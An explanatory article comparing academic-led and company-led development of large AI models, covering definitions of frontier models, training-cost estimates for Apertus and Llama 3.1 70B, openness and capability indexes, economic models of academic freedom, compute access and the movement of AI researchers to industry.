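# Academic-led and company-led development of frontier AI models

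## What counts as a frontier model and an academic-led project

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest level reached so far. The best-known examples are large language models, programs that learn from text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build almost all of the strongest ones. Universities, public consortia and nonprofit institutes also train large models, most of them well below the frontier, and tend to publish far more about their methods than companies do. A project is company-led if a firm that answers to its owners directs the work, and academic-led if university researchers direct it, regardless of who pays or supplies the computers.

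### Where the frontier lies

The word "frontier" has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with danger, and on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), along with the view that the term is just hype. The commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit use relative capability, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise sets no fixed threshold for size or compute. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model because its rivals improve. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, instead defined a frontier model as one that might be capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Which models meet that definition can also change, since society's defences can improve.

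Lawmakers want a measurable threshold, so they use the number of calculations needed to train a model. The EU AI Act sets the threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ and a former US executive order set its own at 10²⁶, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). California's 2025 law also uses 10²⁶ and includes later rounds of training in the total, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, a problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* had already raised.

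### How developers make a model

Apertus is an example of academic-led development, and Llama 3.1 70B of company-led development. The Swiss technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus in September 2025. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024. Both models have 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

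Developers start by gathering text, mostly from the web, and cleaning it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the Swiss model of the same name, describes removing toxic passages, personal information, and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they did so after the original crawl. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used about as many for Llama 3, up from 1.8 trillion for Llama 2.

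In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to improve the next ones. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. To make it a good one, developers use post-training. They first train the model to imitate sample conversations, then steer it toward the answers that people, or other models standing in for them, rate highest. They can also use this stage to teach a model to reason through problems at length.

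Developers next test the model for skill and for harm. Meta had specialists try to get harmful answers from Llama 3.1 on chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. The Apertus team probed its models by hand on some similar topics and found nothing that it thought should delay publication. Developers then release the model, which can mean anything from offering it on a paid website to publishing the whole recipe for making it.

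### Why compute dominates the bill

A rule of thumb puts the calculations in pre-training at 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token's forward pass through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about four more. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

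The next step is chip speed. On paper an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Training usually needs 16-bit precision, which halves the speed to about 990 trillion. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that. One GPU-hour (one such chip running for an hour) then delivers:

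990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 4.4 million GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median price of $3.26 an hour for reserved H100s in November 2026. At that price, the run costs about $14 million.

This estimate is somewhat optimistic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the real Apertus run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations and around 6 million GPU-hours, so the chips ran at roughly 32% of peak speed, not counting failures and downtime. With overheads, they think a team could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At the same price, that doubles the bill to $29 million. Meta reports 7.0 million GPU-hours for its 70-billion-parameter model, so the company was no more efficient than the universities here.

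Rental prices affect the estimated cost about as much as efficiency does. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' broader composite index stands at $2.82, and Sarı's median for on-demand chips is $3.92. The same 4.4 million hours therefore cost between $7.5 million and $17 million, depending on when and how the chips are rented. Posted prices are also an unreliable guide, because most large customers negotiate long contracts in private. A university with time on a public supercomputer pays none of these rates directly, although the machine itself still cost money.

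Other steps take much less machine time than pre-training. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that converting the entire Apertus text into tokens took about 60 machine-hours. Pre-training took around 1.5 million machine-hours, counting four chips to a machine.

Company accounts also support this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, found that compute for research and for serving customers made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 62% of those of the Chinese company Z.ai in the first half of that year, and 57% of those of MiniMax, also Chinese, in the first three quarters. Staff accounted for 30%, 23% and 15%, respectively. The sample is small, and the Anthropic figures come from press reports, while the Chinese ones come from stock-market filings. Still, given what AI researchers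 earn, one would expect staff to be the cost that rivals compute, and it was less than half of compute spending at each company.

The cost of a single training run also understates the cost of developing a new model. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A team that already knows what works can skip much of that work, which is probably part of the reason a publicly funded project can train a 70-billion-parameter model.

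### Four questions that place a project

Who directs the work? Who pays? Who employs the staff? Who owns the result? The typical answers separate four kinds of institution.

| | Directs | Pays | Employs the staff | Owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Professors | Research grants, the university, sometimes company gifts | The university; many are doctoral students | The university or its researchers, who usually publish |
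| Public consortium | Several public bodies together | Governments, often with supercomputer time instead of cash | Each member separately | The members, usually under an open licence |
| Nonprofit institute | Its own management, under a board | Donors and grant-makers | The institute | The institute, which has no shareholders |
| Company | Executives who answer to the owners | Investors and customers | The company | The company, which may keep it secret |

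Hardly any project fits just one row. Apertus is academic-led, because its three leads and whole core team work at EPFL and ETH Zurich. But the national supercomputing centre owns the machine it was trained on, and the training code builds on NVIDIA software. The paper by Coles and colleagues has co-authors from NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE, and two of the project's advisers came from a law firm.

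The OSAI Index, a catalogue of open models hosted by Radboud University in the Netherlands, lists more mixed projects. Microsoft and Peking University share credit for WizardLM, and the Finnish company Silo AI built Poro with TurkuNLP, a university research group. Sometimes different kinds of institution handle different stages of training. The company Databricks built Dolly by training Pythia, a model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, further. Stanford made Alpaca by post-training a model that Meta had pre-trained, so only the cheaper stage of Alpaca's training was academic.

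When the four answers conflict, a project counts as academic-led or company-led according to who directs it. Outside support, such as a government grant to a company or chips donated to a university, does not change the classification. The other answers still matter, especially ownership, because the owner decides what the public gets to see. Some researchers work for a university and a company at once, which blurs the question of employment. The answers can also change over time. All four can change when a spinout company takes over work from a university laboratory, even if the same people continue it.

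### From paid access to fully open

The most closed developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API (a connection for other people's software). Outsiders can send questions to these models but cannot inspect them. A more open approach is to release the weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Meta did this with Llama 3.1. Its licence permits commercial use but forbids certain applications, and Meta describes the training text only as a mix of publicly available online data. Other developers also publish detailed methods or a large part of the data.

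A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and method, so that others can retrain it. Apertus came with its weights, training code, evaluation software, copies of the model saved partway through training, and scripts that rebuild the training data. Outsiders can therefore check what data the model was trained on and at what point in training, but retraining it would take the same 6 million GPU-hours as the original run.

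A developer that releases a model's weights gives up some control over the model. It can quickly shut down a service or change its rules, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove a model's safety training by training it further, which is one reason Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered the data before pre-training.

### What the two indexes measure

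The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes two scores that make these comparisons less subjective. One, the *Openness Index*, awards up to 18 points and rescales the total to 100. Six points are for availability, meaning whether people can get the weights and on what licence terms. The other twelve are for transparency about the training data and method, again counting both disclosure and licence. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, Apertus and the Institute of Foundation Models' K2 models share the top score of 89, or 16 points. All of them lose two points on the data licence. OpenAI's o3 is at the bottom with a score of 6, or one point. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models scores 83, so high openness is not limited to academic projects.

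The score does not measure a model's quality or whether anyone has reproduced it. A higher score is not always better, since Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that safety, competition and regulation can be reasons to withhold something. Assessors also have to assign each release to a predefined category based on what its developers have published. The OSAI Index divides openness into 14 different criteria, including peer-reviewed papers and hardware documentation, but it was last updated in July 2025.

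The Intelligence Index measures capability. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Many of the tasks are long. In the most heavily weighted knowledge-work test, a model must search thousands of files from a simulated business project and produce the documents a professional would. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the suite as mainly English text. The firm scores other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately, so a project like Apertus gets no credit in the index for its 1,811 languages. None of the nine tests is a hazard benchmark, which measures how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests.

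Scores from different versions cannot be compared. The October 2026 revision dropped four tests, added three and replaced a fifth with a harder edition, so a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. Many models, including the 14 tied for first place on openness, have no current score. Even when two models have scores, the scores alone are not enough to explain the difference. Besides a model's design, the machine-learning writer Raschka lists training data, post-training, tool use and computing time per answer as possible causes. The kind of institution that built the model is another possible cause.

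### A difference of size

Few academic-led models have been at the frontier. Coles and colleagues describe Apertus as a first for academia at its scale, but it falls below both the European and the Californian compute thresholds. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, came out more than a year before Apertus. By Meta's count, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, over five times as many as Apertus. Company spending has since grown far larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic put at least $5.9 billion of compute into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That would pay for about 400 training runs at $14 million each.

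A comparison of the best company model with the best university model mostly reflects differences in budget, so comparing models of equal size reveals more about the institutions. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are a good pair because they have the same number of parameters and were trained on about the same number of tokens. Apertus took 6 million GPU-hours and Llama took 7 million, although Meta's model is 14 months older.

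## What universities and companies reward

University researchers, such as those who built Apertus, gain most from publishing a result before anyone else, while companies such as Meta, which built Llama 3.1 70B, gain most from selling something their rivals lack. Economists worked out many of the consequences of this difference long before large language models existed, mostly with biology and drug development in mind.

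### Credit and profit

*Toward a New Economics of Science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) traces the difference between science and technology to their reward systems. Scientists make their results public, while technologists keep theirs secret or claim them as property, even when the work is the same. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model with 20% less compute. At a university, the researcher gets no credit until other people can read about it. A company benefits most while its rivals don't know about the method, because only its own costs fall.

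Under the rule of priority, the first person to publish a discovery gets nearly all the credit for it. This gives scientists a selfish reason to produce knowledge, a public good that markets supply badly because any number of people can use it without using it up, and it is hard to charge for once it is out. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a scientist is working well, but they can see who published what and when. Because a race with one winner is risky for everyone in it, universities combine the prize of recognition with a fixed salary. According to David's *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, rapid disclosure also lets other scientists quickly discard unreliable findings and build on the rest.

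The system also has drawbacks. Dasgupta and David point out that who makes a discovery matters a great deal to the competing researchers but not to society. Several teams may therefore chase the same result, and each has a reason to withhold its data until it publishes.

Dasgupta and David conclude that open science is good at increasing the stock of knowledge but entirely unsuited to making as much money as possible from it. Companies can do that, but they won't fund enough open science, so the public has to. They think society benefits from having both systems side by side under different rules. But they consider this arrangement fragile and warn that well-meant changes, such as pushing universities to transfer more of their work to industry, could do unexpected damage.

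### Who should direct the work

The public-good argument explains why governments should subsidise research, but not why the money should go to universities, since a government could pay a company to do the research and publish it. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a reason for having universities, based on who controls the work.

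In their model, a line of research is a chain of stages, and it yields a product only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can do the practical work, which advances the line with probability p, or pursue some other interest, which does not advance it. The scientist learns which option is more appealing only after studying the result of the previous stage. The practical work is more appealing with probability α.

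A university lets the scientist choose. A company can't credibly promise to, because its manager will want the practical work done whatever the scientist prefers. Let z be the extra pay that would make up for having to do the less appealing work. A scientist who joins a company expects this to happen with probability 1 − α, so the company must pay (1 − α)z on top of the university wage, R. If completing the stage is worth Π, the expected gains with one scientist are:

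University: αpΠ − R

Company: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z

The company's gain minus the university's is (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so the company is the better place for the research if pΠ is greater than z. Equivalently, the university is better if the pay gap, (1 − α)z, is larger than (1 − α)pΠ, the expected value lost when scientists who are free to choose work on something else.

For example, if p = 0.2, α = 0.5, the university wage is $60,000 and the company wage is $160,000, then the pay gap is $100,000 and z is $200,000. The switch happens when 0.2 × Π = $200,000, or Π = $1 million.

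| Value of completing the stage (Π) | Expected gain at a university | Expected gain at a company |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $3 million | $240,000 | $440,000 |

The research is worth doing only at a university at $700,000, but at $3 million it is worth doing at either a university or a company, although the university wastes too many opportunities.

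Π tends to be small early in the chain because many later stages can still fail. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. At the last stage, wages are trivial next to the payoff, and the priority is for everyone to work on the drug. After the first stage, the other nine might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, so completing the first stage would be worth only about $10 million. If that stage needed a team of 20 on the wages above, it should move to a company only if Π exceeded $20 million, so the work would belong in a university.

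In this model, starting a line of research in a company and moving it to a university later is never the best plan. But research can also leave the university too soon. In an example with eight stages, the best plan keeps the first three in a university and gives a 7.8% chance of a finished product. If a company takes over after the first stage, as soon as the idea is worth anything to it, the chance falls to 4.4%. Company scientists are expensive, so the company hires only about two for the next stage. The example exaggerates the loss, since it sets academic wages at zero and lets universities hire without limit. But it shows how moving a project to a richer institution can reduce the number of people working on it.

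In an extended version of the model, scientists' other interests sometimes open up new lines of research that are too far from a product for a company to pursue. Companies in the model therefore develop an idea more narrowly than universities do. As support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after going public. They admit that this is not a sharp test, since the study did not compare the firms with universities.

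Real institutions are less extreme than those in the basic model. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. Their explanation is that managers must work to understand a project before they can direct it. That work becomes more worthwhile as the payoff approaches, so a company that starts out rather like a university should become stricter as its product nears completion. Universities can use prizes and citations to encourage practical work, but paying academics enough to always choose it would generally cost more than hiring them at a company and telling them what to do.

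### Adding the cost of compute

The model includes only wages. Adding a compute bill that is the same in both places would reduce both expected gains equally, so the switch would still come at $1 million. The model therefore helps explain who should direct a project, but not who can raise the money for it.

The training cost does affect whether the project is worth starting. If training costs $14 million, as estimated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the company breaks even when success is worth about $71 million. The university breaks even at about $141 million, because half the time its scientists work on something else after it has paid for the chips. Both values are far above the $1 million at which company direction becomes the better choice, so a company should direct any run that is worth paying for.

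Two things could offset the university's disadvantage. First, it might not have to pay for the chips until its scientists have settled on the practical work. It would then waste no compute, and its lower wages would matter again. A shared public supercomputer comes close to this, because other researchers can use any time the project gives up. Second, the university's funders may value results that nobody can sell, such as a training method that anyone can study. A company would leave most of that value out of Π.

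### What scientists will pay for freedom

The argument depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Comparing the salaries of different people is a poor test of this because the best scientists can often get both more money and more freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc at leading universities and medical centres. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had at least two. Stern asked about salary, whether the employer allowed or rewarded publishing, and whether the scientist could continue existing research.

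Across all the offers, the more science-friendly jobs paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Stern compared only offers to the same person, these jobs paid about 17% less (an estimate of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary). Williams (2015) rounds this to 20% in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, while Aghion and colleagues put Stern's estimates at 20–30%. The pattern was similar among non-academic jobs alone, so low university pay doesn't explain it.

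The sample is small, and the reason for the discount is less certain than the discount itself. Williams notes that young scientists might accept less money because publications will help them get a better job later. If so, freedom itself may be worth less to them than it is in the model. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the price of giving up publishing varied widely. Some would do it for nothing, while abler and better-trained scientists tended to ask for more. An average discount therefore doesn't show that a company could hire some scientists cheaply and could hardly hire others at all.

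The estimate comes from biologists' job offers over 20 years ago, so it is weak evidence about what AI researchers want today, but it gives a sense of scale. A 20% discount on a $200,000 salary saves $40,000 a year, or $2 million for a team of 50, which is a seventh of the $14 million compute bill. Researchers who will accept lower pay are therefore a much bigger advantage for testing an idea that needs two people and a few chips than for pre-training a large model.

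### Papers, grants and release dates

Training a large model involves a lot of work that doesn't make a good paper, such as cleaning data, finding faulty chips and restarting the run at night. A doctoral student needs a thesis with identifiable results of their own, which a place in the middle of a long author list does little to provide. The student may be better off testing a clever idea on a small model, even if the project needs a reliable data pipeline more. A professor who insists on the pipeline acts like the manager in the economic model and takes away some of the freedom that made the student cheap to hire. Universities can partly avoid the problem by employing professional engineers whose careers don't depend on papers.

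Companies can reward dull work more easily than universities can. Equity (a share in the company) gains value if the whole product succeeds, so it rewards the engineer who fixes the pipeline as well as the researcher who has the idea. But one engineer at a large company has almost no effect on the share price, so the company's power to assign people to a task probably matters more than equity.

*Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a chapter on innovation policy, argues that grants are probably the best way to support early-stage research, ahead of patents, prizes and procurement contracts. This fits the model well, in which academic freedom is worth most in early research. But a typical three-year grant suits a study with a definite end better than an AI model that needs regular replacement. In that time, the team has to recruit people, obtain computer time, build its software and train the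 model, while companies release new ones. When the grant ends, the people who know how to maintain the system may have to leave.

A company can use revenue from one model to develop the next, which gives it a reason to keep a team together. But a startup must show progress before its money runs out, and a company with a fixed release date may set aside research that won't be ready in time. Academic projects can spend longer on a question that isn't tied to a product, as long as they produce papers along the way.

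Neither universities nor companies are good at publishing failures. A company has good reason to record a failed experiment, but much less reason to tell its rivals, who might otherwise waste money on the same mistake. A university researcher is free to publish the failure but gets little credit for being the first to find that something doesn't work. Fully open projects do better when they release training logs and intermediate copies of a model, because outsiders can then see some of what went wrong without anyone writing a paper about it.

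Companies do publish some successes. Stern's result suggests that they do so partly because permission to publish makes a job more attractive, which lets the employer pay less. A company may also give away a model if it makes its money from something else, such as advertising or chips. These motives can disappear if the model becomes the main product.

Universities have a steadier reason to publish than companies do, but researchers who get there first are rewarded more for the paper than for usable code and data. Universities also have commercial interests. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities patent and sell discoveries made with federal money, and Aghion and colleagues cite a rise in patents granted to university scientists from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998. A professor who plans to found a company has the same reason as any founder to hold back the most valuable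 details.

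## How models, computing and researchers moved to companies

The economic model of Aghion and colleagues implies that research should move from universities to companies as it gets closer to a valuable product. Development of large AI models has moved this way in about fifteen years, along with most of the chips and many of the researchers.

### Counting notable models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable AI models in 2025. Companies built 87 of them and universities built one. Companies and universities built another five together, and other organisations built the remaining two.

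The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand. They include a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations. To meet the citation criterion, it must rank in the top 10% of AI publications from the same period, as Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues explain in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024).

These rules probably undercount academic work. Whoever can afford the largest model tends to set the state of the art. Citations build up slowly, and the survey uses a snapshot from February 2026, so models from late 2025 had little time to collect any. The criteria also don't count publishing the training data or covering neglected languages. Apertus, which is Swiss, seems to be missing, since the survey lists only two notable European models in 2025, one from France and one from the United Kingdom.

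Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database, so the academic count for 2025 may still rise. But even with a dozen more academic models, companies would still account for 81% of the total.

Only one model on the list came from universities alone, but universities also took part in others. Tsinghua University has four credits for 2025 and the University of Illinois has three. Nearly all of these credits must therefore be for joint work with companies.

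Until 2014, academia produced more notable models each year than industry did, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 policy brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. From a set of 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues selected those in the top quarter for training compute compared with others of the same time. University laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only company researchers were building 81%. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, writing in *Science* in 2023, also described industry's growing dominance in both the inputs and outputs of AI research.

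When Besiroglu and colleagues did their analysis, ProtT5-XXL was the largest academic-led self-supervised model, a category that includes language models. It was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model. The gap was smaller for Apertus, which used about 18% of the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

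Money explains only part of the change. Besiroglu and colleagues also point to a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters, since doctoral students tend to work alone or in small teams. Many leading company laboratories belong to cloud providers, or have deals with them, and get their chips cheaply. Some academics prefer questions that need little compute, because a small improvement on a well-explored problem is worth more to a company than to a scientist.

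Academics have also changed what they study. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Free models from companies let university groups do useful research they could not otherwise afford, but the companies have already chosen the design and training data.

### What university researchers can use

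In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better-off could keep them for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. The sample is small and consists mostly of doctoral students. The researchers recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

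Khandelwal and colleagues then worked out what such hardware can do. They timed a few training steps for several published models, trying many combinations of software settings, and extrapolated to a full run. These are their best times for three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models:

| Parameters | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
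| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

With the best settings, the smallest of these models would take 18 days to train on four A100s (an older NVIDIA chip), compared with 41 days with default software. Part of the saving comes from faster code that gives the same result. The rest comes from methods that save memory, such as discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, or splitting the model's data among the chips. These methods add work, but they free up enough memory to process more text at once, which can make training faster. The original developers trained the same model on 64 GPUs for three days, so the best settings also cut total chip time by almost two-thirds.

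A university group willing to wait can therefore pre-train a small language model and run controlled experiments on it. Only 17% of respondents said they did pre-training, all of it on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Training the largest model in the table takes about 6,100 H100 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of what Apertus took.

The chips also have to work together. During training, a model typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameters, the planned adjustments and some running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, but a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 0.64 terabytes, so the model must be spread over several machines with very fast links between them. In the survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run a job across machines.

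### Owning chips and getting thousands at once

Universities have bought clusters larger than these individual allocations. According to Stanford HAI, Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin bought 600 and Princeton bought 300. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. The startup xAI was training a model on 100,000.

The 6 million GPU-hours behind Apertus give a way to compare them. Suppose that each cluster did nothing else, never broke down and lost no efficiency as it grew:

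| Chips available | Time for a run of the size of Apertus |
|---|---|
| 8 H100s, the top of the usual academic range | 86 years |
| 300 (Princeton) | 2.3 years |
| 384 (Harvard) | 1.8 years |
| 600 (University of Texas at Austin) | 14 months |
| 100,000 (xAI) | 2.5 days |

Texas could have trained such a model in about 14 months, but hundreds of researchers share a university cluster, and none of them would want to wait that long for someone else's job to finish. Survey respondents already complained of waiting two or three days for a few GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

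Owning chips for steady use is much cheaper than renting them, although renting seems the natural choice for a large training run, which needs thousands of chips for a few months and then none. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price leaves out electricity, repairs and staff, so the real difference is smaller.

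For a single large run, however, renting is cheaper than buying. Khandelwal and colleagues price a machine with two H100s at $60,000. At that rate, the 4,096 chips that could train Apertus in 90 days would cost about $123 million. Renting them for the 90 days would cost about $29 million at the November 2026 price used earlier. Buying therefore pays off only if the cluster stays busy for at least a year. One project can't keep it busy that long, but a whole country's researchers easily could.

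Besiroglu and colleagues name two shared public computing programmes that aim to narrow the gap between universities and companies, the US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource. The US National Science Foundation is also funding Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas for researchers nationwide. But a programme that shares its chips fairly among a thousand projects can give each only a small allocation. For one team to train a large model, the programme has to give it thousands of linked chips and turn most other applicants away for a time. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, Switzerland's universities were soon to share 10,000 H100s, a rare case of a public programme big enough for both many small projects and a large training run.

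Meanwhile, company clusters keep growing. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 600 chips in Texas are about 1/28,500 of that capacity. If a university buys a cluster and keeps it for two years, its share of the world's capacity falls by more than 90% at this rate of growth. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026).

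The gap is smaller among ordinary research projects. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and found that teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of purely academic teams. About 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best academic ones, and many company researchers therefore used much the same hardware as academics. The gap is in the thousands only for the few projects that train the largest models, and companies have since stopped publishing most details of those projects.

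### Professors who leave

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted the AI professors who left North American universities. They searched LinkedIn, partly using the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences, and checked 4,086 profiles for new jobs in business. They found 211 tenured or tenure-track professors who left fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded startups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search appeared to cover only 71% of AI professors at the four universities they checked.

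Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the AI professors who left universities, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon University lost 16 professors, all with tenure. The average university had only seven AI professors, so a single resignation could remove much of its AI expertise. Those who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost AI professors, the departing professors accounted for around 5% of the AI faculty's citations between 2005 and 2011 but almost 19% by 2018.

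To see whether this affected students, Gofman and Jin followed 504 founders of AI startups who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left in the years before a class graduated. They found an effect only for tenured professors who left four to six years before graduation, before many of the students enrolled. A one-standard-deviation increase in these departures was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders and 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less per startup. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students never got to learn from these professors.

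They tested several other explanations. Universities that lost professors attracted as many holders of prestigious doctoral fellowships as before, so weaker students are probably not the cause. Most founders started their companies in a different city from their university, so a local downturn is also an unlikely cause. Startups in other areas of information technology didn't suffer, which suggests that the problem wasn't a decline of the whole university.

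The result is still less certain than the count of departures. Gofman and Jin measured departures in nine ways, combining three groups of professors with three time periods, which makes it more likely that a pattern would appear by chance. The effect is also small in absolute terms. An average university produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop means one fewer founder about every 30 years.

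Other studies cover researchers below the rank of professor. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that those who moved to industry tended to be highly cited, early in their careers and working on deep learning, the method behind today's large models. Their *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found a similar pattern and reported that leading institutions lost the most. It also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move.

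That decline could partly reflect secrecy, since only published work can attract citations. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) can follow people who stop publishing, because it links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to confidential Census records of their jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021. Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and nonprofit institutes, so these figures somewhat overstate the share in companies.

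Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers than the comparison would predict and had over six times as many patents. About 70% were still in industry within five years of leaving academia. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and estimated that moves to top technology firms result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year, and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

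University researchers still write most AI papers. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of papers rose only from 27% to 32% over about two decades, while its share of patents rose from 86% to 95%.

### Pay and dual appointments

The pay gap is largest among the highest earners. Akcigit and colleagues found that an industry researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. An academic at the same percentile earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021, so the gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. These figures understate the gap because the records exclude unexercised stock options and gains on shares that people already hold.

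Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation over the same period. Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because the growing field took on more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less. The typical professor's pay may therefore not have fallen by that much.

Researchers who moved to industry gained 63% more than those who moved between universities, compared with 23% for scientists in general. Someone who turns down a 63% raise earns 39% less than they could have, about twice the discount that Stern found among biologists. But the comparison only includes people who took an industry job, and many who stayed at universities may never have had such a good offer.

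Companies have since offered pay that universities can't come close to matching. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security. The average computer science professor in the United States earned $113,000 in 2024, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief, so the offer was enough to pay about 550 professors for the same four years. That offer was an extreme case, but the brief puts the total pay of an AI research scientist at a company like Meta at $335,000, about three times the professor's salary.

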